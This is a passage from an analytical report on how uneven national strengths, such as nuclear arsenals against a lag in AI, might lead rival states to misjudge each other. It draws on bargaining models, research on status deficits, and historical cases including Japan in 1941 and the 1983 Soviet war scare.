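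The gap could also widen if AI systems greatly speed up AI research. Suppose Corland always reaches Arvia's level one year later. If AI lets Arvia do four years' worth of research in one year, Corland will still be one year behind, but that year will represent as much progress as four years did before. Corland could use the same research tools once it had them, but it would fall further behind if the tools needed more compute than it could get. Vedyakhin already expects Russia to fall further behind because it has limited computing power.

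### Wealth and compute without nuclear arms

Some states have the opposite mismatch. Japan has no nuclear weapons but makes materials and tools that chip factories need. In 2022 it joined South Korea and Taiwan, which also have no nuclear weapons, in banning high-tech exports to Russia. The bans helped to hold back AI in Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than any other state.

The Gulf states have used their wealth to attract data centres, which are hard to protect. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon later said it could not restore access to data at two of them, The New Indian Express reports. A nuclear arsenal might not have prevented the strikes, since Russia's did not stop Ukraine from attacking Yandex.

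## Why might uneven strengths lead states to misjudge each other?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". A government that overestimates its strength demands too much, a rival that is also confident in its own strength refuses, and they learn by fighting which of them was wrong. A Kirkus review at the time highlighted the book's conclusion, contrary to accepted opinion, that peace is safer when one side is clearly stronger than when the two are evenly balanced.

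Rivals find it harder to recognise clear superiority when a state is strong in one domain and weak in another, because they can accept the same figures and still disagree about which domain matters most.

### The bargaining model

War harms the governments that fight it, so some division of what they are disputing should suit both sides better than fighting. Disagreement alone therefore does not explain why they fight instead of settling. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) sought to explain why governments sometimes fail to find such a division.

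He gives the example of two people who can either agree how to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20). Both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30, and these splits make up the bargaining range. But if both are certain they will win, fighting seems worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can give them both that much.

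The same reasoning works for any two states. Let the disputed prize be worth 1, let p be each side's own estimate of its chance of winning, and let c be its cost of war as a fraction of the prize. State A will accept nothing below p_A − c_A, and state B nothing below p_B − c_B. They have only 1 to share, so no settlement exists when

p_A + p_B − 1 > c_A + c_B.

The left side measures how far the two estimates overlap. If both estimates are correct, they add up to 1, so the overlap is zero and a settlement exists as long as war has any cost. The model assumes the states can divide the prize and neither likes gambling for its own sake. Fearon thinks most disputes are divisible in principle, because governments can pay each other or link the dispute to other issues.

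### A worked example

Suppose two states, Corland and Arvia, have equal nuclear power, but Corland has a tenth of their combined economic power and a fiftieth of their combined AI power. Both governments accept these figures, but Corland thinks nuclear arms matter most and Arvia thinks wealth and AI do.

| Domain | Corland's share | Arvia's share | Weight Corland gives it | Weight Arvia gives it |
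|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Economy | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| AI | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Corland multiplies each of its shares by the weight it gives that share and adds the results, rating itself at 0.4 + 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.412. Arvia does the same with its own shares and weights and gets 0.1 + 0.36 + 0.392 = 0.852. If each treats its score as its chance of winning, the two estimates add up to 1.264, an overlap of 0.264.

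Corland puts its own chances of winning a war at 41 per cent, while Arvia puts Corland's chances at 15 per cent, a difference of 0.26. If war would cost each side 0.1, the combined cost is 0.2, which is less than that difference, so no settlement satisfies both. Bargaining can therefore fail even if Corland does not think it is the stronger state. If war would cost each side 0.15, the combined cost is 0.3 and a settlement exists.

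The disagreement over weights matters only because Corland's strengths are uneven. If Corland held 0.2 of the power in every domain, it would score 0.2 under any set of weights, and the two governments would agree. In this model, the overlap cannot exceed the gap between Corland's largest and smallest shares, which is 0.48 here. Raising Corland's AI share to 0.3 would reduce the overlap to 0.18, and a settlement would exist even at the lower cost.

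The weakest step in this example is treating a score as a chance of winning. Baldwin would object that the chance depends on what the states are fighting over, since warheads are more useful for defending a homeland than for seizing a distant island. Nobody has measured the weights that real governments give each kind of power. The example shows how accurate figures could lead to deadlock, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

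### Why governments might choose different weights

Under Fearon's strict definition of rationality, two rational governments can reach different estimates only if one knows something the other does not. He attributes disagreement over how to interpret shared facts to "bounded rationality", meaning that the problem is too complex for people to work out fully. He considers this entirely plausible but leaves it out of his strictly rational theory. Blainey goes further and blames national moods that distort military judgement.

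Governments can easily disagree in this way about AI because they have little experience of using it in war. The *Introduction* to a roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review* observes that users of a new technology tend to swing between unreasonable scepticism and overconfidence. A sceptical government and an overconfident one would disagree about how much weight to give AI, even if they had read the same test results.

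A government also has reason to play down a domain in which it lags, as Putin may have done with AI. But Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, finds that Russian leaders have repeatedly presented AI as essential to national power and Western progress in it as a threat. This is evidence that Moscow gives AI more weight than Corland does. Leaders may also misstate their views in public to improve their bargaining position, so their speeches are a poor guide to how much weight they give each domain.

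### Agreeing on strength but misjudging resolve

Fearon also shows that war can occur without the disagreement about relative strength that Blainey describes, if one government misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer.

Suppose Arvia and Corland agree that each has an even chance of winning, and war would cost Arvia 0.1. Arvia doesn't know Corland's cost, but thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is 0.3 and a 40 per cent chance that it is 0.1. Arvia can safely demand 0.6 of the prize, because Corland would accept that in either case. If it demands 0.8, Corland will give in if its cost is high and fight if its cost is low. The larger demand is worth 0.64 to Arvia on average, compared with 0.6 for the safe one, so Arvia makes it and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war.

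This model measures the cost of war relative to the value of the prize, so the cost is low for a government that cares intensely about the issue. The leading state cannot infer from its AI lead how much the lagging state cares. If Arvia assumes that a technologically backward rival is also timid, it will demand too much. A separate danger, called the commitment problem, is that the lagging state fears what the leader may do later. This fear can cause war even when both sides judge the present correctly.

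### Does the cost of nuclear war settle the matter?

Deliberate nuclear war would be so destructive that both sides would prefer a settlement, even if they misjudged each other. The two estimates can overlap by at most 1, when both sides are certain of victory. If each side would lose five times the value of the prize, their losses would add up to 10, far more than the overlap, so a settlement would always exist. But governments can also compete by taking steps that are much less destructive or that only risk a nuclear war.

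Brinkmanship means raising the danger of a war that neither side wants in the hope that the other will back down first. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) note in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that the Cold War superpowers did this despite knowing that nuclear war would ruin both. The paper argues that in the Berlin and Cuban crises, each side was sure how much harm the other could do but unsure which of them would run the greater risk.

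The same model can describe a crisis if p is each side's estimate of the chance that the other will back down. If nuclear war would bring each side a loss worth five times the prize, and the crisis has a 2 per cent chance of causing one, each side's expected loss is 0.1 of the prize's value. With the estimates from the worked example, both governments would rather enter the crisis than accept any available settlement. At a 3 per cent risk, the expected loss rises to 0.15, and a settlement becomes possible again. A government that underestimates the risk may therefore enter a crisis it would otherwise have avoided.

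The other possibility is limited war. Under the "stability-instability paradox", when neither side dares to start a nuclear war, both may feel freer to fight or arm others at lower levels. The roundtable's *Introduction* suggests Ukraine as a possible case, since Russia invaded and Western governments supplied advanced weapons, yet both avoided nuclear use. It also cautions that it is too early to draw firm lessons. The war shows that nuclear powers can do each other serious harm without nuclear escalation. But Russia's most obvious misjudgement was about Ukraine, so the war is not evidence that a disagreement between Russia and the West about their relative strength caused the invasion.

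### Strength that a government cannot show

Arvia and Corland could, in principle, share information until their estimates matched, but Fearon explains why states often don't. A state gets a better deal by looking stronger, so it has reason to exaggerate its strength, and its rival has reason to doubt its claims. In July 1914, for example, Germany's foreign secretary expected "some blustering" from Russia and discounted its warnings. To be believed, a government usually has to do something that a weaker or less determined one would avoid, such as mobilising troops, which can itself make war more likely.

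Nuclear weapons are unusually easy to reveal. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square and let satellites observe their bases. Missiles are very hard to stop even when an enemy knows about them, so a state loses little by revealing them and makes its threat believable.

Many other military advantages disappear when the enemy learns of them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls these clandestine capabilities. A new tank still works after an enemy has seen it, but an enemy that learns of a flaw in its software can fix it. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring told the Soviets, and the Americans took years to recover even part of the ability.

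A government with such an advantage has three unattractive options. It can stay silent, but then the advantage deters nobody. It can claim the advantage without proof, but the enemy will probably think it is bluffing. Or it can prove the claim, which shows the enemy what to fix.

Green and Long's argument about cyber operations, submarines and stealth aircraft also applies to part of a lead in AI. A rival government can test a country's public models or estimate how many chips it has. It can't easily tell whether the country's armed forces have used AI to find a flaw in the rival's air defences, and the country can't prove that they have without revealing the flaw. Other uses of AI are less likely to lose their value when revealed. If AI lets Arvia plan supply routes faster, Corland may be unable to stop it even after learning about it.

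Green and Long (2020) conclude in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more willing to reveal an advantage if they could duplicate it and if the rival may struggle to counter it. AI could therefore make disclosure easier in some cases. If Arvia's systems find new flaws faster than Corland can repair them, Arvia can disclose one as proof and keep the others secret. But if each flaw takes years to find, Arvia has good reason to stay silent, and Corland will continue to underestimate it.

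A government can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective and apparently fed them false technical details. Green and Long report that a 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. The deception may have strengthened deterrence, but it depended on misleading the Soviets about the technology.

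Visible equipment can mislead too. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns in view on deck and looked more formidable than American ships, which kept their better missiles inside the hull. Even specialists struggle to judge advanced weapons in peacetime. AI is even harder to judge by eye, because two data centres can look alike in satellite images but run very different systems.

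Secrecy can also mislead the government that keeps the secret. Green and Long describe war games in which American participants could not learn about secret weapons and had to trust that they would work. One game designer called these weapons "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a weapon may fail when its owners need it if it was too secret for them to practise with realistically. Arvia's leaders could therefore overrate their own AI as easily as Corland underrates it.

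### Hidden advantages in a nuclear crisis

Secrecy is most dangerous when it hides a weakness in a state's nuclear forces. Gartzke and Lindsay examine cyber attacks on nuclear command and control, the sensors, headquarters and communication links that leaders need to detect an attack and order a launch. An attacker that breaks in secretly knows it has less to fear from retaliation, but it can't tell the target, because the target would then repair the damage. The target keeps relying on a deterrent that may no longer work, and stands firm in a crisis where it would have compromised if it had known.

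Suppose Arvia and Corland both use Corland's weights from the worked example, so they agree that Corland's chance is 0.412 and Arvia's is 0.588. Arvia then secretly gains the ability to disable half of Corland's nuclear forces. Corland's real nuclear share falls from a half to a third, and Arvia now puts its own chance at 0.721, while Corland still puts its own at 0.412. The two estimates add up to 1.133, an overlap of 0.133, even though neither government has reasoned badly. This disagreement meets Fearon's strict standard because it comes from private information.

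What happens next depends on what the target discovers. Gartzke and Lindsay distinguish six situations, which include false alarms as well as real intrusions.

| What the target discovers | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely, because only the attacker knows that the balance has changed |
| An intrusion it cannot repair | The rival can bluff, or the target may launch for fear of losing its weapons | The attacker can demand concessions, or the target may launch for fear of losing its weapons |
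| An intrusion it repairs | Mistrust grows | The states agree on the balance again, but mistrust grows |

"Thermonuclear Cyberwar" argues that the most dangerous crises are between a strong and a weak state, such as the United States and North Korea or Israel and Iran, because the stronger state is better at breaking into its opponent's networks and the weaker one is less able to detect the intrusion. The paper, written in 2016, places Russia among the top cyber powers and argues that deterrence between Russia and the United States is more likely to hold. If cyber strength comes to depend on frontier AI, Russia's lag in AI could move it towards the weaker position.

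Gartzke and Lindsay think cyber attacks slightly increase the risk of such a war, which is already tiny because nuclear crises are rare. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War*, Lindsay also stresses how difficult it is to gain secret control of these systems remotely.

Researchers disagree about whether the possibility that its systems are compromised would encourage a government to strike first or to show restraint. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* compares both views and argues that the structure of a country's networks determines how feasible and effective an attack would be. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that suspicion can make leaders cautious, but they expect vulnerable states to underestimate the problem. This seems reasonable, since a successful intruder leaves no evidence of how much it can do.

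### Answering in a different domain

A state that lags in AI may be unable to respond in kind to an attack that uses AI. It can instead rely on cross-domain deterrence, which uses means from one domain to counter a threat in another. If Arvia uses AI to shut down Corland's power grid, Corland might threaten Arvia's satellites, its trade or, in the extreme case, its cities.

Stronger states also threaten to answer one kind of attack with a different kind of response. The United States has warned that it will answer cyber attacks at a time and place of its choosing, using whatever means it considers appropriate. Gartzke and Lindsay think this kind of threat can discourage the most destructive cyber attacks. It does little against everyday intrusions, because a threat to start a war over stolen files isn't credible.

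Both sides struggle to decide what counts as an equivalent response. They can compare a strike on one missile base with a strike on another, but there is no accepted view of how many hours of blackout justify destroying a satellite. If they weigh these harms differently, Corland may regard its threat as proportionate while Arvia dismisses it as a bluff. Theory offers limited help so far. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* inspired researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, to write *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, which adds a second domain to the standard game of nuclear brinkmanship. They offered it only as a first step towards more complete models.

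The roundtable's *Introduction* warns that many satellites and communication networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A state might attack one to win a conventional battle, and its opponent might mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. But non-nuclear weapons can also let leaders respond without crossing the nuclear threshold. A lagging state that has lost its other options may have to choose between making a nuclear threat and giving in.

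### Russian and Western ideas of deterrence

Governments can also misjudge each other because they mean different things by deterrence. Zatsepina explains that the Russian term *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back" than to "deterrence". In Western usage, deterrence centres on threatening to respond if an opponent acts. The Russian concept includes steps taken in advance to limit what an opponent can do, in peace as well as war, and it combines military and non-military means. A cyber operation that Moscow regards as restraining NATO could therefore look to NATO like the start of an attack.

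Russian doctrine has also linked the domains more closely. The 2014 military doctrine extended strategic deterrence to precision conventional weapons, information operations and threats in cyberspace and outer space. In a 2020 policy document, Russia reserved the right to respond with nuclear weapons to non-nuclear threats that endanger the state's survival. The 2024 version stresses keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. If Russia believed that an AI-assisted attack threatened the state's survival, it could respond under its doctrine by means other than AI, including nuclear weapons.

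Zatsepina cites a case in which Western analysts probably misread Russian strategy. They assumed that Moscow was exploiting a "yield gap", an advantage in smaller nuclear weapons that would leave Washington without a suitable reply. The Russia specialists Michael Kofman and Anya Fink found that Russian strategy rested instead on the belief that the United States had only limited interests in a distant regional war. The mistake matters because building more small warheads would address a yield gap but do much less to persuade Moscow that Washington cared enough to fight.

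The contrast is less sharp than Zatsepina sometimes suggests. She says the West prefers transparency and mutual vulnerability, yet the American warning about cyber attacks is deliberately vague about the response. The roundtable's *Introduction* also discusses the work of the historian Francis Gavin, who argues that the United States never fully accepted that other countries' nuclear weapons should deter it. Both governments use ambiguity when it suits them, so the difference is partly in emphasis.

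Zatsepina draws on official texts, speeches and other scholars' work on Russian strategy. These sources are good evidence that the concepts differ, but weaker evidence of what leaders would do in a crisis. She argues that AI could make existing misunderstandings worse, though she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. A system trained mainly on Western ideas of deterrence might classify a Russian warning as preparation for an attack, and an analyst who shared those ideas would have little reason to question that classification.

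## Have past mismatches between kinds of power led to war?

Models can show how uneven strengths might cause a war, but not whether they ever have. The oldest attempt to find out is based on status inconsistency theory, which holds that a state is more likely to use force if it ranks high on some dimensions of power or prestige and low on others. Political scientists have tested the theory statistically since the early 1970s, with mixed results. Most of these tests looked at a different kind of mismatch from the one between nuclear arms and AI, but some historical cases resemble it more closely.

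### Galtung's theory of aggression

The theory comes from Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist who helped to found peace research. In *A Structural Theory of Aggression* (1964), he classed people, groups and nations as "topdog" (T) or "underdog" (U) in each of several rankings. A nation classed as TUT might be militarily strong, poor and industrialised. He asked which combinations were most likely to produce aggression, loosely defined as a drive to change things even against the will of others.

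He thought states at the top or bottom of every ranking were not the main source. Those at the top already have most of what the system offers, while those at the bottom lack the weapons, money and contacts they would need and may not imagine themselves at the top. He argued that slave and caste societies lasted a long time because the same people ranked low in every respect.

Galtung expected trouble from states in mixed positions, and Corland, with its large arsenal and weak AI industry, shows why. Other governments treat Corland as an equal in arms control talks but ignore it when they write rules for AI, which constantly reminds it of its low rank in AI. Its high military rank gives it resources that a state weak in everything would lack, and also makes it feel entitled to rank high in other areas.

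The argument about resources depends on Galtung's assumption that a state can use one high rank to improve another, as when it uses an industrial economy to build an army. Warheads are much harder to convert into other kinds of power, so Corland might have the grievance without a useful way to act on it.

Galtung expected violence only if a state had already tried other ways of raising its low ranks and its culture had some practice in violence. He also thought small gaps between ranks would have little effect. The danger arises when there are several rankings but not very many. With only one, a state's ranks can't conflict, and with very many, it can take pride in several high ranks and put up with a low one. The danger grows when there are few states. In Galtung's worst case, there are only two, and each outranks the other in one respect.

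Galtung made one risky prediction, about a country that was plainly China. Other countries were then keeping its Communist government out of the United Nations, and Galtung wrote that his hypothesis would be "very wrong" if China did not become aggressive within a reasonable time. China clashed with the Soviet Union on their border in 1969, but it also invaded Vietnam in 1979, eight years after the Communist government had gained China's UN seat. The prediction was hard to prove wrong because Galtung did not specify the form of aggression or the length of a reasonable time.

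### What the statistical tests compare

Most tests compare a state's capabilities with the recognition it gets from other states. Researchers have usually measured recognition by the number and rank of the diplomats that other governments send it. A state that ranks fifth in capabilities and twentieth in recognition has a status deficit. The standard index of capabilities combines population, steel, energy use and military resources in a single score, which hides the differences between kinds of power that matter for mismatched polarity.

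In *Boys and Their Toys*, Johnson and Shreve (2023) describe the early results as mixed. Michael Wallace (1971, 1973) used data from the early nineteenth century to the 1960s and found that larger deficits were associated with more frequent and more severe conflict. James Lee Ray (1974) found no relationship in Europe between 1816 and 1970. Maurice East (1972) studied the years after the Second World War, but later accounts of his result differ. Johnson and Shreve write in one passage that he found less conflict where deficits were larger, but cite him elsewhere as evidence for the opposite. In *Between dominance and decline*, Onea (2013) counts him among those who linked inconsistency to war.

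Thomas Volgy and Stacey Mayhall (1995) also found a link, but argued that it depended on the structure of the international system at the time. That could explain why the earlier results conflict. But with only one history to study, a relationship that appears in some periods and not in others may be due to chance. The disagreement lasted partly because few people worked on it. Paul, Larson and Wohlforth write in *Status in World Politics* that the research of the 1960s and 1970s never grew into a sustained programme, because the field's main debates in the following decades were about other things.

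*Status Deficits and War* (Renshon 2016) introduced a new measure of status based on the whole network of diplomatic ties, so that recognition by a prominent state counts for more than recognition by an obscure one. It also used the network to sort states into communities and compared each state with others in its community. States with larger status deficits were more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes, and deficits within a state's own community mattered most. H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians, adds in a review of Renshon's later book that states seeking status tend to attack weaker opponents, because they gain most by doing better than others expect.

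Renshon also found that starting or winning a conflict raised a state's status over the next five and ten years. *Status from fighting* (Ward, 2020) attributes this kind of result to a statistical error. Researchers adjust for capabilities because strong states may both fight more and attract more diplomats, but they had wrongly assumed a straight-line relationship between capabilities and diplomatic rank. When Ward corrected this, starting a dispute no longer appeared to raise a state's rank, and winning one helped less. Leaders may still believe that fighting brings respect, but they would often be wrong.

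Even the link between status deficits and conflict may not be causal. Suppose several governments come to distrust Corland and withdraw their ambassadors. Their distrust lowers Corland's measured status and also makes war more likely.

States may also respond to a status deficit in ways other than war, such as buying conspicuous weapons. Johnson and Shreve studied arms imports between 1965 and 1999. They ranked states each year by military strength and by position in the network of defence pacts, and treated the gap between the two ranks as the deficit. In states with larger deficits, conspicuous weapons such as fighter jets, large warships, tanks and air defence systems made up a larger share of arms imports. Among regimes dominated by one leader, those with the largest deficits bought status symbols for about 50 per cent of their imported aircraft and 18 per cent each of their imported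 ships and land weapons. These shares were much lower where the two ranks matched.

One of Johnson and Shreve's examples is the F-104 Starfighter, a showy American jet that Pakistan wanted even though American officials considered it expensive, hard to fly and prone to accidents. Security could explain part of the pattern, since a state with few allies has more reason to buy its own fighters. Johnson and Shreve adjusted for the strength of each state's allies and, for aircraft and land weapons, for threats to its territory, but such adjustments are never complete. If they are right, a state that lags in AI might respond by paying for a showy national model. Vedyakhin has compared countries that have their own language models to a "nuclear club", which suggests that some Russians already see AI this way.

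Russia also shows why recognition is hard to measure. *The Status of Status in World Politics* (MacDonald and Parent, 2021) notes that scholars disagree over whether status mainly means a state's standing or its membership of a select group. Russia belongs to the most exclusive group, the permanent members of the UN Security Council, but the other members of the G8 excluded it from their meetings in 2014.

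A mismatch between capabilities and recognition can shrink while a mismatch between kinds of capability grows. Yu's (2025) master's thesis, *Remeasuring Status in the International Relations*, finds that states' attributes and recognition generally moved closer together between 1960 and 2015. In the same period, the Soviet collapse left Russia with a superpower's arsenal but a much smaller economy.

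### When the leader fears falling behind

Onea comes closer to the idea of mismatched polarity because he ranks states separately by economic capabilities, military capabilities and prestige, which he defines as success in war and diplomacy. He also focuses on the leading state rather than the rising one. A rising state will be stronger later, so it has good reason to avoid fighting the leader now. The leader has what he calls status anxiety, a fear of losing its rank to a particular competitor. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, so he expects the leader to take greater risks to keep its rank than the rising state takes to improve its own.

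Onea's main cases are Britain's rivalries with France from the 1740s and with Germany from the 1880s. He uses them to check that the idea is plausible, not to prove it. He also includes the United States, which overtook Britain in industry in the 1890s. British leaders were uneasy about this, and the two countries had disputes, but they did not become lasting rivals.

Germany may have had two motives for war before 1914. Its power had grown faster than its standing relative to Britain, and it feared that Russia would overtake it. Onea points out that Germany was conciliatory towards Britain from 1912 and belligerent towards Russia, which suggests that fear of decline was the more dangerous motive.

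Onea and Galtung disagree about which mismatches are dangerous. Galtung thinks the danger comes from unevenness itself. Onea thinks anxiety is greatest, and war most likely, when a rival is catching up economically, militarily and in prestige at the same time, so a rival that is strong in only one domain should cause less alarm. If he is right, American leaders will worry more about China, which competes with them in almost everything, than about Russia. The statistical tests can't settle this disagreement because they don't compare one kind of capability with another.

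### Japan in 1941

Japan had the grievances Galtung's theory requires. Johnson and Shreve describe how the Western powers hesitated in 1919 to give Japan control of Shandong in China and blocked its proposal to write racial equality into the charter of the League of Nations. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 then limited Japan to three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States could have. Galtung used Japan as an example of a country that industrialised quickly and wanted territory to match.

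By late 1941 Japan had ten aircraft carriers, while the United States had three in the Pacific. But the United States had an economy more than five times as large as Japan's and made more than ten times as much steel. Japan had also bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina.

Japanese leaders knew about the economic gap. In August 1941 a government institute simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had promised success for only the first six months to a year. Many of his colleagues hoped that early American defeats would persuade Washington to accept a settlement, so their worst misjudgement was about American resolve.

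Japan's leaders were also running out of time. In 1940 Congress had approved a huge naval building programme, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of the size of the American fleet in 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944. In November 1941 the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, warned that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing. Japan attacked while the United States was still converting its economic lead into ships.

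Japan had been much poorer than the United States for decades without attacking it, so the mismatch alone cannot explain the war. The oil embargo and Japan's long war in China gave its leaders more immediate reasons to act. German victories in Europe had also left the British, French and Dutch colonies in South-East Asia poorly defended. The case supports the claim that a mismatch is dangerous when it is about to disappear better than it supports the claim that a mismatch is dangerous in itself.

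### Berlin in 1948 and 1949

In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals into the western sectors of Berlin, in a dispute over a new currency and plans for a West German state. The crisis came close to Galtung's worst case because each rival was ahead in one kind of military power. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs, about 50, but few aircraft that could carry them. Soviet forces in eastern Germany vastly outnumbered the Western garrisons in Berlin and could have taken the city.

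The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin despite the American nuclear monopoly, and its superiority on the ground did not force the Western powers out. Both sides avoided the steps most likely to start a war. President Truman rejected a proposal from General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, to send an armed convoy to the city, and Soviet forces did not shoot down the planes that supplied it. Truman also sent B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones sent to Britain had not been modified to carry atomic bombs.

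Stalin lifted the blockade of West Berlin in May 1949, after Western planes had supplied the city for more than ten months. He and many Western officials had misjudged how much cargo the planes could deliver in winter, which they could not have learned by comparing the two sides' bombs and divisions.

Both sides might have been just as cautious if neither had held an advantage in any weapon. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, which had ended three years earlier, and neither Western voters nor their governments wanted another war.

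### The Soviet war scare

The closest precedent for a nuclear power that lags in AI is the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. It had more nuclear warheads than the United States, but its economy was stagnating and it was falling behind in electronics, which worried Marshal Ogarkov. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, launched Operation RYaN, which had intelligence officers abroad look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights on late in government offices.

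A 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, describes a KGB computer model built for the same purpose. The model combined about 40,000 weighted items on military, economic and political strength to score Soviet power against American power, which was fixed at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or above, but by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45. If it had fallen below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

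If the model had counted only warheads, the Soviet Union would have scored above 100. The KGB in effect used a single ranking like Waltz's, in which weakness in other areas outweighed nuclear strength. In the earlier bargaining example, Corland gives most weight to the domain where it is strongest, so it demands too much. The KGB's weights instead made a nuclear equal feel dangerously weak. A lagging state can cause trouble by underrating itself as well as overrating itself.

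In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. American intelligence agencies judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent attack. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that Soviet fears had been real and that the United States had underestimated the danger, though some historians still think later accounts exaggerate the scare. Reports from RYaN, the Soviet intelligence programme that watched for preparations for a nuclear attack, are weak evidence of what Moscow believed, because some officers reported signs of an attack that they did not take seriously themselves.

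Soviet leaders also had a more direct worry than their economy. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which they feared could reach Moscow within about ten minutes. Economic and technological decline probably made this threat harder to bear, since it left less hope of catching up, but nobody can separate the two effects. The decline did not lead to an attack, and after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, it became one of his reasons for seeking arms control agreements.

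### West Germany and Japan after 1945

West Germany and Japan became two of the world's largest economies during the Cold War without acquiring nuclear weapons or starting a war. In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but it discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy in 1957 and 1958. Japanese officials commissioned a secret study of the nuclear option in the late 1960s. Both countries ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the mid-1970s and accepted international inspections of their nuclear industries.

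Galtung used Germany and Japan as examples of countries whose uneven ranks had led to aggression before 1945. After the war they again had economic strength without the other marks of a great power, but this time they had American protection, access to foreign markets and new political systems. From 1975 they also attended the summits of the leading industrial democracies. Galtung could reply that they had peaceful ways to rise, so his conditions for violence were absent. The reply is fair, but similar reasoning could make almost any peaceful case fit his theory.

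Their mismatch was also the reverse of Russia's. They show that an economic pole need not seek nuclear arms, but they are weaker evidence of how a nuclear pole will act as its other kinds of power decline. A government with a growing economy has reason to be patient, while one in decline may see waiting as worse than fighting, as Japan did in 1941.

### The limits of a few cases

Galtung warned against proving his theory with examples, because there are so many ways to rank states that a determined researcher can find a mismatch behind any war afterward. *Inequality, Culture, and Violence*, a later assessment of his work, also describes his broad concepts as difficult to test.

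He also argued that researchers should ask what share of mismatched states go to war, not what share of the states that go to war are mismatched. Suppose 80 out of 100 states are mismatched and eight of them start wars, as do two of the other 20. Mismatched states make up 80 per cent of the states that start wars, but the risk is 10 per cent in both groups, so the mismatch makes no difference. Nobody has made this comparison for mismatches between nuclear, economic and technological power.

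Japan's attack is enough to show that economic weakness does not guarantee caution, because its government knew its opponent was far richer and went to war anyway. But Japan did not face the threat of nuclear retaliation, and Onea considers that threat one of the main reasons why some rivalries stay peaceful.

The peaceful outcomes are even weaker evidence about the size of the risk. Even if a crisis like the one in 1983 had a one-in-three chance of ending in war, it would usually end peacefully. That war scare is the only one of these cases in which a nuclear power was falling behind a nuclear rival in technology, and one case is too few to estimate how dangerous that position is.

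## Could a lead in AI undermine the nuclear forces of a country that lags?

If AI let a leading country find and destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons, a lagging country like Russia would lose its second-strike capability and would no longer be a nuclear pole, the only kind of pole it is now. Few analysts think any country could do this to Russia or China today. Analysts disagree about the 2030s and beyond, mainly over how cheap AI could make the necessary equipment and how well the targeted country could hide its weapons.

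### What a disarming strike would have to do

A disarming strike is a surprise attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six conditions the attacker would have to meet together. It must keep the victim from launching on warning, destroy the victim's silos, find and destroy its mobile launchers, find and destroy its submarines, and intercept any missiles that survive. The attacker's leaders must also be willing to break the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

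Silos and mobile launchers are difficult targets for different reasons. An attacker knows where the silos are, but only a near-direct hit will destroy one, and the missile may leave first. Mobile launchers, which are large trucks carrying missiles, are easy to destroy but hard to find. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that finding one is not enough, because the truck can keep moving while its location is sent to the attacking forces and their weapons fly there. At 60 kilometres an hour, it could travel 30 kilometres in the roughly half-hour that a land-based missile takes to fly between the United States and Russia.

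Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, and later on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, questioned whether a lead in AI could undermine nuclear forces. Winter-Levy said that one submarine could carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine would probably not win in any meaningful sense.

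An attacker could also try to cut the victim's leaders off from their sensors and forces. The American network that connects them has more than 150 systems, and some states' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Even if the attacker succeeded completely, the victim might still retaliate. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to pass on launch authority if its leaders were dead, though accounts differ on how it worked.

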